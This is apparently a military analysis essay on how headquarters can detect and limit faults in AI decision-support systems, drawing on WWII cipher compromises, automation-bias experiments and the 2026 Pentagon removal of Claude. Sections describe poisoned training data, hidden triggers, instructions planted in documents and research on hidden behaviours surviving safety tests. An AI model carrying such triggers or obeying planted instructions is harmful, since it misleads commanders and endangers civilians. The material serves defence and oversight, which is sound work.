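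American analysts became suspicious on their own. On 18 February the Germans moved two lines of U-boats away from an expected eastbound convoy and towards a westbound one, ON 166, and formed a third group to block its escape. They gave these orders within half an hour, shortly after the Allies radioed the convoy to change course. But OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* recounts that the analysts could not prove what had happened, because they were reading German orders but had no access to the Allied messages that the Germans might have read.

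In May, analysts found proof that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3. A deciphered German message said that at 21:30 GMT on 6 May an expected convoy had been at 43°57′N, 48°25′W, though no U-boat had yet found it. After gaining access to the convoy files, the analysts found an escort's report in that cipher that put convoy HX 237 at 43°56′N, 48°27′W at the same minute. The positions were less than two nautical miles apart, and they differed because the German one was the middle of a square on the German map grid. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June.

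Even with both sets of messages, proof was rare. OP-20-G counted at least 39 confirmed or presumed cases of compromise in the first half of 1943, but identified the source in only 14. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* adds that the British had recorded cases before May. It attributes the delay partly to poor cooperation and a communications system so complicated that nobody seemed to know how often a message was sent, or in which ciphers. Commanders were also reluctant to order an expensive change without certain proof.

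Each side was reading some of the other's traffic and could check it for signs that its own ciphers had been broken. Allied reports hid their source by crediting direction-finding. German rules also required staff to disguise information from deciphered messages, but U-boat command repeated convoy positions almost exactly. OP-20-G thought the compromise might have been impossible to prove if the Germans had followed their rules more carefully. Both navies were therefore wrong to treat a lack of proof as evidence that a cipher was safe.

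### What each defence can find

The convoy files were useful because they let analysts compare German messages with what the Allies had sent. A headquarters needs one team with access to the AI system's logs, its original inputs and the results of operations, even if different offices hold them. That team should not report to the office that runs the system.

Detection can start with records of where data came from. The command's own databases and fine-tuning examples should have records showing who added each item, when, and from what source. These records rarely reveal an attack by themselves, but once staff find one false report, they can trace every nomination that used it. A digital signature also proves that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, although the file may have been false from the start. A headquarters is unlikely to get useful records for the millions of web pages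 used to train a commercial model. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing labels and templates that reveal which source an example came from, since these can act as triggers, but they have not tested the idea.

The most reliable check uses a source that the enemy cannot reach, such as a patrol that looks at the site. Because random checks will probably miss a small attack, the cell should also check where deception would help the enemy most. If all three corrupted nominations are among the 40 along the route of a planned advance, the staff can find them by checking those 40, which takes four days at ten checks a day. They should keep some checks random, in case the enemy learns which places they examine.

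The team can also sort the system's confirmed errors by whether they helped the enemy. If ordinary errors help the enemy half the time, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 would do so is about 2 per cent. The true share will rarely be exactly half, so the cell should estimate it from exercises or earlier operations. The German navy noticed such a pattern when the Allies appeared at all its rendezvous.

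A second model from another supplier can help staff decide what to check. Suppose two sound models disagree about 8 per cent of nominations. In a month with 3,000 nominations, staff would have about 240 disagreements to investigate, or eight a day. If the second model is unaffected and assesses the three corrupted nominations correctly, they will be among the disagreements too. The random sample required ten checks a day and had only a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three.

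That advantage disappears if both models fail together, which they may do even when their suppliers have nothing to do with each other.

| Interference | When both models are likely to fail | A better comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Both suppliers collected the same web pages or bought the same examples | Cases that people have confirmed on the ground |
| Hidden trigger | Both products use the same underlying model | The same case with suspicious words or markings removed |
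| False sensor input | Both models receive the same video | A patrol, or a different type of sensor |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Both models read the document | A person's reading of the original source |

Two products built on the same openly published model deserve particular suspicion. Clarke and colleagues note that one model can pass a trait to another through innocent-looking data, such as lists of numbers, only if both have the same starting point. Similarly, the German forces completely trusted their alternative to Enigma, an enciphered teleprinter, and ordered some units to use it for their most secret information, but Meyer points out that the Allies were reading it as well as Enigma.

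Inspecting the model itself is the least dependable defence at present. A trigger made of two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 2.5 billion combinations. Trying similar phrases may not reveal it, because the models in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments usually behaved normally when they saw something close to the trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' work, an instruction that resembled the trigger did have some effect, producing harmful or hostile answers 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained model. Richard and colleagues observe that even developers cannot interpret a frontier model's internal workings, so they mostly have to judge it by its behaviour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety measures, including tests by people who were trying to expose them. A command should still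 pay a team to attack its system, as Frowein attacked Enigma. Finding a backdoor would be valuable evidence, but the system may still have one even if the team finds nothing.

### Limiting an attack that nobody detects

A headquarters can hope to detect interference that affects many cases, produces answers that contradict an independent source, or leaves a trace in its records. It should not expect to find a rare trigger before the enemy uses it, or to recognise the first few corrupted answers as hostile, so it has to take steps in advance to limit the damage these could do.

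Software that reads outside documents should not be able to change the target database or send orders, so that an instruction hidden in a document can at worst produce a misleading summary. The cell can require confirmation from a separate source for any target nomination close to friendly troops or a protected site, whatever confidence score the system gives. It can also avoid using one model for every function, because a single trigger could corrupt the intelligence assessment, the target list and the supply plan at once if the same model produced all three.

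Such limits can work even when the command is wrong about the threat. In June 1944 the German navy began giving U-boats individual Enigma settings, so that one captured or stolen set would expose only one boat's messages. Rear Admiral Ludwig Stummel, who introduced the change, still maintained that Enigma was unbreakable. By February 1945 individual settings protected nearly all of U-boat command's operational traffic. According to Weapons and Warfare, British codebreakers solved only three of them, each for a short time. The British believed they could have solved more with many more staff and machines, but the war ended before they had to try.

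## How well staff notice a faulty adviser

One version of the target-nomination cell's error limit assumed that its analysts catch four out of five wrong nominations. If they catch fewer, the same AI does more harm, so the cell needs to test that assumption. People who work with automated advice make two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a school that the system labelled a barracks. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them, for example by overlooking a launcher that it left off the list.

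### From doing the work to watching it

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who used an expert system, an early type of AI, in a navigation task. After the system failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide. How much understanding people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people process information passively when a machine does the work. An officer who only approved the software's choice of supply route, for example, has to compare the alternatives for the first time after the software fails.

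That experiment measured slow recovery after a failure. In silent degradation, staff first have to notice that something is wrong, and complacency, a decline in monitoring when a system seems reliable, makes this less likely. Richard and colleagues call complacency and automation bias well-established risks, citing a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They write that as a system becomes more reliable in routine use, operators pay less attention to it and are less prepared to step in.

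In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and compared systems by degree of automation, which rises as software takes over later stages of a task or does more within each stage. By this measure, software that proposes strikes is more automated than software that only marks vehicles on video. According to Richard and colleagues' summary, more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people understand the situation less well and recover worse when the automation fails.

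How far this applies to a real headquarters is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial control, models from human-factors research did little to predict how people performed.

Working in a team may not solve the problem either. The US Army psychologist Michael Hay, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the wrong choice more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding.

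### Experiments with military judgements

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

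People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often after AI advice, an estimated 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of them switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so the figures measure how readily people changed their minds rather than how often the AI misled them. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

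Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

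Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also volunteers from a single course who took the test three years after the civilians. They scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the cadets' figure rests on only about 20 errors. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and a model that degrades unnoticed after testing will still have its old test certificate.

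In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels had no detectable effect on 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire a simulated remote weapon at an approaching person. The labels were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent in the rest. A sample of 81 could miss a small effect, but the cadets seemed to trust their own eyes, which makes sense because they could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. An officer looking at a ranked target list often has no way to make that kind of visual check.

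The largest military experiment found that personnel distrusted AI. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of an AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no automation bias. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Reluctance to approve AI recommendations also doesn't show that staff can pick out the wrong ones. For example, a reviewer who rejected a tenth of recommendations at random would catch only about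 a tenth of the errors.

Senior officers' stated trust in an AI system seems to depend heavily on how accurate they believe it is. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of imaginary AI systems in a large war and rated their trust in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for systems with moderate precision to 0.70 for those with maximum precision. The officers did not use a language model or look for errors, so the survey suggests what would lead them to accept a system, but not whether they would notice it getting worse.

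None of these experiments had participants work with a good system for months before it degraded. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets were new to the adviser and knew they were taking a test.

### When distrust does the damage

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own, wrong judgement. The opposite mistake contributed to the deaths of three airmen in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that the crews had trusted automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them.

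Human intervention sometimes adds risk. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that having a person supervise a machine can give a false sense of security. However, the flight computer does a narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly, unlike software that judges what a building is used for.

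It is hard to say how common excessive distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 229 of 516 trials (44.4 per cent), and civilians at a similar rate. But the 516 trials seem to include those with wrong advice, which should be about half. If so, the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. More probably, the 229 include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

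### Why rare faults get through

Suppose an analyst who looks closely at a nomination doubts 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. If 20 nominations in 100 are wrong, the analyst will doubt 16 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so two doubts in three are justified. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, about one doubt in thirteen is justified. After weeks of mostly unfounded doubts, the analyst learns to ignore them, which is reasonable while the system is good. But if the error rate then rises to 20 in 100, nobody tells the analyst that most of these doubts are now justified.

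Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people in experiments made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if staff watch it less closely. If a system gets 10 nominations in 100 wrong and staff catch 80 per cent of them, 2 get through. If a better system gets 2 wrong and staff catch 40 per cent, 1.2 get through. But if the better system degrades to 10 errors in 100 and staff still catch only 40 per cent, 6 get through, three times as many as with the weaker system.

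Time pressure makes faults harder to notice. Richard and colleagues report that the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over from automation, and often matters more than experience. An analyst who reviews 100 nominations in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. At 500, that falls to less than a minute. The command should therefore limit the system's output to what staff have time to examine.

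### When the system shows only one option

In the aircraft experiments, participants saw the aircraft as well as the advice. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries more about what staff never see. He calls it a "triage trap" when AI determines which options reach the commander. Suppose three buildings could be an enemy headquarters, and the software shows only the one it rates most likely. The commander can approve or reject that building, but has no reason to ask about the other two.

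Talbert distinguishes automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight, from cases where the system doesn't show them the alternatives. Training officers to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but doubting the target on the screen will not reveal the targets left out. He therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

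Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras. A man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted others where it had more confident matches. An analyst rewound the video only after a separate sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, so there is less evidence about these errors than about people following bad advice.

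Human staffs, like software, narrow the options before they brief a commander. But a commander can ask a staff officer which options were dropped and why, and the officer will usually remember. Software can provide this information only if it records what it filtered out. Showing three options instead of one helps little if all three depend on the same outdated database entry. The cell could have an analyst examine a few discarded items each day, and occasionally have a small team search one area without seeing the system's list.

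### Getting staff to judge for themselves

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before they see the system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists such "cognitive forcing" among the methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. In the cell, an analyst would look at the picture and write "barracks", "school" or "unsure" before the AI's label appeared.

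In both aircraft experiments, participants recorded their own answers before seeing the advice, and some still switched to wrong advice. Since every participant recorded an answer first, the experiments cannot show how much doing so helped. If this step took three extra minutes per nomination, 100 nominations a day would require five more hours of work. The cell could reserve it for sites near civilians and a random sample of the rest. The recorded answers would also show whether analysts and the AI were starting to disagree more often.

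Talbert proposes a quicker version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation but must record a judgement before seeing its confidence score. He would also require whoever authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. He concedes that people under pressure may find ways around such rules or follow them mechanically, and that the rules may be impractical in missile defence, where crews have only seconds.

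Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, especially when they were hard to follow or merely made the advice sound more plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found something similar, particularly for people who know little about AI. CSET warns that language models can also invent justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

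*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether analysis written by a language model helped people judge another AI's predictions about income and reoffending. Two ways of presenting the analysis did not significantly change participants' accuracy, how often they relied on the AI when it was wrong, or how often they overruled it when it was right. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between approval of AI recommendations and approval of human ones. Removing the gap is an improvement if the AI's recommendations are sound, but it could do harm if they are not.

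Staff do better with quick access to the evidence itself, such as the original picture and the date someone last confirmed what was there. The software should also make questioning a target as easy as approving it. Talbert points out that if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, approval becomes the default.

Displaying uncertainty can improve people's reliance on a system in some tasks, according to Richard and colleagues. But a display that still shows high confidence after drift encourages analysts to approve targets they should question.

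### Planting errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert stored images of weapons into pictures of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. The cell could similarly add false nominations to its analysts' work.

If the cell plants two errors a day, it will have 20 results after ten days. Analysts who catch 80 per cent of errors will find at least 13 of the 20 about 97 per cent of the time, while analysts who catch only half will do so about 13 per cent of the time. The cell can therefore tell fairly quickly whether its assumption of an 80 per cent catch rate is badly wrong. If it is, the cell has to tighten the AI's error limit.

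The planted errors should resemble those a degraded system would make, such as an old barracks entry for a building that now has a playground. If they are obvious, the results will overstate how well analysts catch real errors. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep analysts alert, so the catch rate may fall if the cell stops.

A planted false target could lead to a real strike, unlike a fake weapon in a picture of a suitcase. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted items. The software should withdraw each item as soon as the analyst decides on it, before it can reach a commander or the shared database. Analysts should never assume that a strange nomination is only a test. The cell should suspend planting if it cannot guarantee the withdrawal.

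### Tracking how often staff reject advice

Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a system's advice. They warn that approval rates are ambiguous, because they rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit.

The rejection rate alone is also ambiguous. Suppose the system makes 100 nominations and 5 are wrong. One team rejects 4 wrong nominations and 2 correct ones, while another rejects 1 wrong nomination and 5 correct ones. Both teams reject 6 per cent, but the second approves four times as many wrong nominations and loses more good targets. The cell therefore needs to check samples of both rejected and approved nominations, and to compare the rejection rate with the system's results on known-answer tests.

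| System's accuracy on known-answer tests | Rejection rate | What to investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Whether the improvement is large enough to explain the fall |
| Steady | Falling | Whether staff are checking less carefully |
| Falling | Steady | Whether staff are missing the new errors |
| Steady | Rising | Whether staff have lost trust, or have found a fault that the tests miss |

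Setting a target for the rejection rate would make it an unreliable measure, because analysts could meet the target by rejecting nominations at random. Analysts may also lean towards approval to protect their careers. Hay argues that a commander who follows personal judgement and is wrong may seem reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Analysts will report doubts more honestly if their superiors do not penalise them for careful rejections that turn out to be wrong.

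## Four cases in which a command knew it had lost a source

Staff who catch a faulty system and switch it off still have to make the decisions it supported. No well-documented case exists of a headquarters doing this with AI during a battle. The nearest evidence comes from commands that lost an important source and knew it. The British Admiralty could not read Atlantic U-boat messages for ten and a half months in 1942. Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, lost two sources within about two weeks that summer. Ukraine went without American intelligence for about a week in March 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from its classified systems.

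### The Admiralty's U-boat chart, February to December 1942

The Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room charted every U-boat it believed to be at sea, and the Admiralty used the chart to steer convoys around them. Rodger Winn, a barrister with no naval career, ran the room. In the second half of 1941, his best source was deciphered Enigma messages, which often gave the U-boats' positions and orders.

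On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched from an Enigma machine with three rotors to one with four. The extra rotor had 26 positions, so the British codebreaking machines had 26 times as many settings to search. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park had known for months that the fourth rotor was coming, but they had no machines fast enough for the larger search. They had also used the U-boats' codebook for weather reports to help guess the text of messages, and the U-boats replaced it on 20 January. From February until 13 December the codebreakers solved the settings for only three days' messages.

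Winn's other sources kept working. Direction-finding stations on shore took bearings, and the point where several crossed gave a rough position. Aircraft and escorts reported sightings, and merchant ships reported attacks. The British could also still read the three-rotor Enigma that the Germans used in home waters. The Germans used it to arrange escorts for U-boats leaving and returning to port, so Winn knew roughly how many were at sea and when each had sailed.

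He knew much less about where they went next. A U-boat cruising at 10 knots covers 240 nautical miles a day, so three days after a sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of 1.6 million square nautical miles. Winn narrowed this down using what he knew of U-boats' habits, such as how long they took to reach a patrol area and how much fuel they had left. His rule was to treat his best estimate as fact until something contradicted it. This put a heavy load on one man, and Winn collapsed from exhaustion around the end of 1942, according to *Very Special Intelligence* by his deputy, Patrick Beesly.

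Submarines sank 1,160 merchant ships that year, including 119 in November. That month the Admiralty told Bletchley Park that the U-boat campaign was the only one in which the war could be lost unless Bletchley helped. The year's losses can't be attributed to the blackout alone, because the number of U-boats also more than doubled. The table's figures for ships and U-boats come from Stephen Roskill's official naval history, *The War at Sea*.

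| Month | Were the British reading the Atlantic traffic? | Ships sunk by submarines | Operational U-boats | Ships sunk per boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | Yes | 32 | 80 | 0.40 |
| January 1942 | Yes | 62 | 91 | 0.68 |
| April 1942 | No | 74 | 121 | 0.61 |
| July 1942 | No | 96 | 140 | 0.69 |
| October 1942 | No | 94 | 196 | 0.48 |
| January 1943 | Yes, with delays | 37 | 212 | 0.17 |

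The average U-boat sank about as many ships in April and July as it had in January, before the blackout. The rate had already risen in January because the U-boats had moved to the American coast, where ships sailed alone and were sometimes visible against the lights of towns. Decrypts could do little for these ships because there was no convoy to reroute. Winn had warned the Americans in January that U-boats were on their way, but the US Navy made little use of the warning. Weak defences in American waters also contributed much to the losses in June, the worst month.

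The blackout probably did the most damage in the autumn, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. The fairest comparison in the table, between the two Octobers, suggests that each boat sank about a fifth more ships without British codebreaking than with it. This estimate is rough because the Allies had more escorts and better radar by October 1942, which should have lowered the rate, while the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which should have raised it. Storms kept many U-boats from attacking in January 1943, so that month's low figure is weak evidence for the value of codebreaking. In March 1943, submarines sank 108 ships although the British could read the traffic for most of the month.

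Historians disagree about how much decrypts mattered. Jürgen Rohwer estimated that rerouting based on them saved about 300 ships in the second half of 1941. At the same rate, rerouting would have saved more than 500 ships during the blackout, but that assumes the Allies could have rerouted ships in 1942 as easily as in 1941. In *Decoding History*, W. J. R. Gardner treats decrypts as one of several influences, along with escorts, aircraft and shipbuilding.

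The blackout ended through luck and courage. On 30 October, sailors from HMS Petard boarded a sinking U-boat, U-559, in the eastern Mediterranean and recovered the current weather codebook. Two of them drowned while searching for more. U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a position where it had no effect, so the British could find the settings of the first three rotors on their existing machines and then had only 26 positions of the fourth to try.

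### Rommel's two sources, June and July 1942

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo, sent Washington detailed reports on British strength, plans and morale. Italian agents had copied his code at the US embassy in Rome in 1941, and German codebreakers could pass the contents of his reports to Rommel within a day or so. The British learned of the leak from German messages they had deciphered. The Americans changed the code in late June 1942, just as Rommel was advancing into Egypt after capturing Tobruk.

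Rommel still had a radio-intercept company under Captain Alfred Seebohm. It listened to British units in the field, whose operators often gave away names and positions through careless talk. The company worked close to the front for better reception. On 10 July Australian troops attacked near the coast at Tel el Eisa, broke through the Italian division in front of the company and overran the company itself. Seebohm was fatally wounded, and the attackers captured many of his men and papers. The British learned from the papers how much their radio operators had been giving away, and tightened their procedures.

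Neither source recovered its former value before the campaign ended in May 1943. Rommel relied on air reconnaissance, patrols, prisoners and a rebuilt intercept company. The new company's operators were less experienced and were listening to a more careful enemy. British control of the air also limited what German pilots could see.

Rommel's setbacks are hard to attribute to the loss of intelligence alone. On 1 July, German tanks ran into a defended position at Deir el Shein that their commanders did not know was there. They took most of the day to capture it and lost 18 of their 55 tanks. An up-to-date report from Fellers might have mentioned the position. But Seebohm's company was still operating that day and had not found it either, and Rommel was advancing so fast that he had little time for reconnaissance. At the end of August, his attack at Alam Halfa met deeper minefields than he expected.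 By then he was short of fuel and under constant air attack, and the British knew his plan from deciphered Enigma messages, so he might well have lost that battle even with both of his sources intact.

### Ukraine, March 2025

The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky on 28 February. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, confirmed the pause on 5 March. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Washington agreed to lift it.

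Long-range strikes suffered most clearly, because Ukraine used American information to find targets for weapons such as HIMARS rockets. Ukrainian users also lost access to satellite images that the US company Maxar supplied through an American government programme. Reports differed on whether warnings of Russian air attacks continued. Time magazine quoted unnamed officials who said Ukraine had become less able to detect Russian bombers taking off, while other accounts said the United States had withheld only information for offensive operations.

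Ukraine's own drones kept watching the front. France said it was still supplying intelligence, and Britain was reportedly still supplying it too, although it could not freely pass on material from the United States. Ukraine could also get radar images from ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company. But the allies had fewer satellites and could not replace American intelligence in a week. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France now provided two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He did not explain how he had measured this, but if the claim is even roughly right, the replacement took months to build.

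The week-long pause also tested only part of Ukraine's dependence on American intelligence. An airfield or ammunition depot found in February was usually still there on 11 March. Launchers and command posts move much more often. If one launcher in ten moves every hour, as in the earlier example of record ages, a day-old position is wrong 92 per cent of the time. Losing the intelligence would therefore have hurt strikes on mobile targets almost at once, while the list of fixed targets stayed useful for longer.

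The main dispute concerns Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine had invaded in August 2024. During the pause, Russian forces broke through towards Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there, and on 13 March Russia said it had captured the town. Time's sources said that the pause had helped the Russian advance and led to hundreds of Ukrainian deaths. But Ukraine had lost much of its ground in Kursk before March. Russian drones had been attacking the main supply road for weeks, and North Korean troops had reinforced the Russian side. On 8 March Russian soldiers also crawled through a disused gas pipeline and came out behind Ukrainian positions.

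Russia made no comparable breakthrough elsewhere on the front that week, which counts against the pause as the main cause. The pause may still have increased losses during the retreat, because troops withdrawing along a single road need to know what is approaching it. Without records of which warnings stopped and when, any estimate of this effect is a guess.

### The Pentagon and Claude, 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Scientific American reported. The Pentagon used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon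 insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes.

On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products. The formal designation followed in the first week of March. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", and only she could grant them. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

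The deadline slipped twice, from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The last two dates came from nearly identical memos that each allowed 180 days, but Davies issued the second four weeks after the first, which restarted the count. The Air Force then took 49 days of the new period to write its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors had a harder task, since software companies often build on one another's products and a user may not know that a program relies on Claude.

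Vincent reported that on 10 September, two weeks after the original deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. By mid-October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). The removal therefore took about seven months, and US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran for at least the first weeks of the removal.

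Finding other suppliers was quicker. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Maven's users moved to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the same two models joined GenAI.mil on 31 August. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, is cleared only for unclassified data, so adding the models there did not replace Claude on the classified networks.

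The best account of the early effect on users comes from Reuters, which interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors in March. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Developers had lost a widely used coding tool and agents they had built to sift data. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

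Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude or expected the dispute to end. A command that expects a model to return has less reason to learn to work without it, and the court case gave staff some reason to wait. In August a district judge called the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent reported in October that a group of former officials wanted the court to reconsider (*Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

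Michael later said the change had "been great". Sankar said it had not hindered operations, Belfiore reported. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven, so neither is a neutral judge. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models.

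Nobody has published error rates from before and after the switch, which is more troubling because the switch was so fast. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, yet Maven had changed models well before September. Perhaps his estimate was too cautious, or the Pentagon sped up its checks. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department did not add enough staff or testing capacity to match its longer list of vendors. Users may therefore have moved smoothly to models whose faults nobody had measured.

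### Warning, alternatives and experience

| Case | Warning | What still worked | Staff experience with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty | Months | Direction-finding, sightings and the home-waters Enigma | Daily use before the loss |
| Rommel | Little or none | Air reconnaissance, patrols and prisoners | The most skilled radio operators were gone |
| Ukraine | Days at most | Its own drones, allied intelligence and commercial images | Three years of war, but few substitutes for American satellites |
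| Pentagon | Six months, then seven | Claude itself during the change, then other models | Long practice with Claude, little with its replacements |

Warning helped only where people could act on it. The Admiralty knew that the fourth rotor was coming but could not build faster machines in time, so the warning did little to shorten the blackout. The Tracking Room coped because it already combined several sources every day. When the decrypts stopped, Winn's staff kept plotting bearings and sightings, though with less information. A headquarters whose analysts see only Maven's fused picture would be worse off if it lost that picture, even if every sensor still worked, because the analysts would have to go back to reading raw reports.

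Rommel kept other sources, but he lost the people who knew how to get the most from one of the best. He could replace the radios much faster than the operators' knowledge of British habits. A headquarters could lose similar knowledge without any fighting if it posts its last experienced manual targeters elsewhere because the AI is working well.

The alternatives also have to be independent of what failed. The home-waters Enigma remained readable because it used the older machine. Some of Britain's intelligence for Ukraine came from the United States, so the pause restricted that too. The Pentagon had only one language model on its classified networks, which Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute. Eight suppliers are now cleared, which eases that problem, but a headquarters still needs a working network to reach any of them.

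No command in these cases lost its AI without notice. The Pentagon could move one task at a time and keep Claude running until each replacement was ready. A cell that rebuilds one workflow a week can move 26 in six months, but if the model disappears overnight, the cell has only the workflows it has already rebuilt. In March, Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Claude had failed that day, the staff running the campaign might have had to work for weeks without a language model, unless officials had waived the usual security checks.

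## Planning how to work without the system

Armed forces have long planned for lost communications, and a headquarters can adapt much of that planning to the loss of its AI. It must also plan for an AI that is still running but wrong, and decide in advance which work to drop, because people will not produce as much as the AI did.

### What existing doctrine offers

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to expect disruptions to their communications. It prescribes mission command, which lets subordinates keep working towards the purpose of an operation when they cannot ask for orders. The idea comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. British and NATO doctrine also use mission command, and the American publication implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces.

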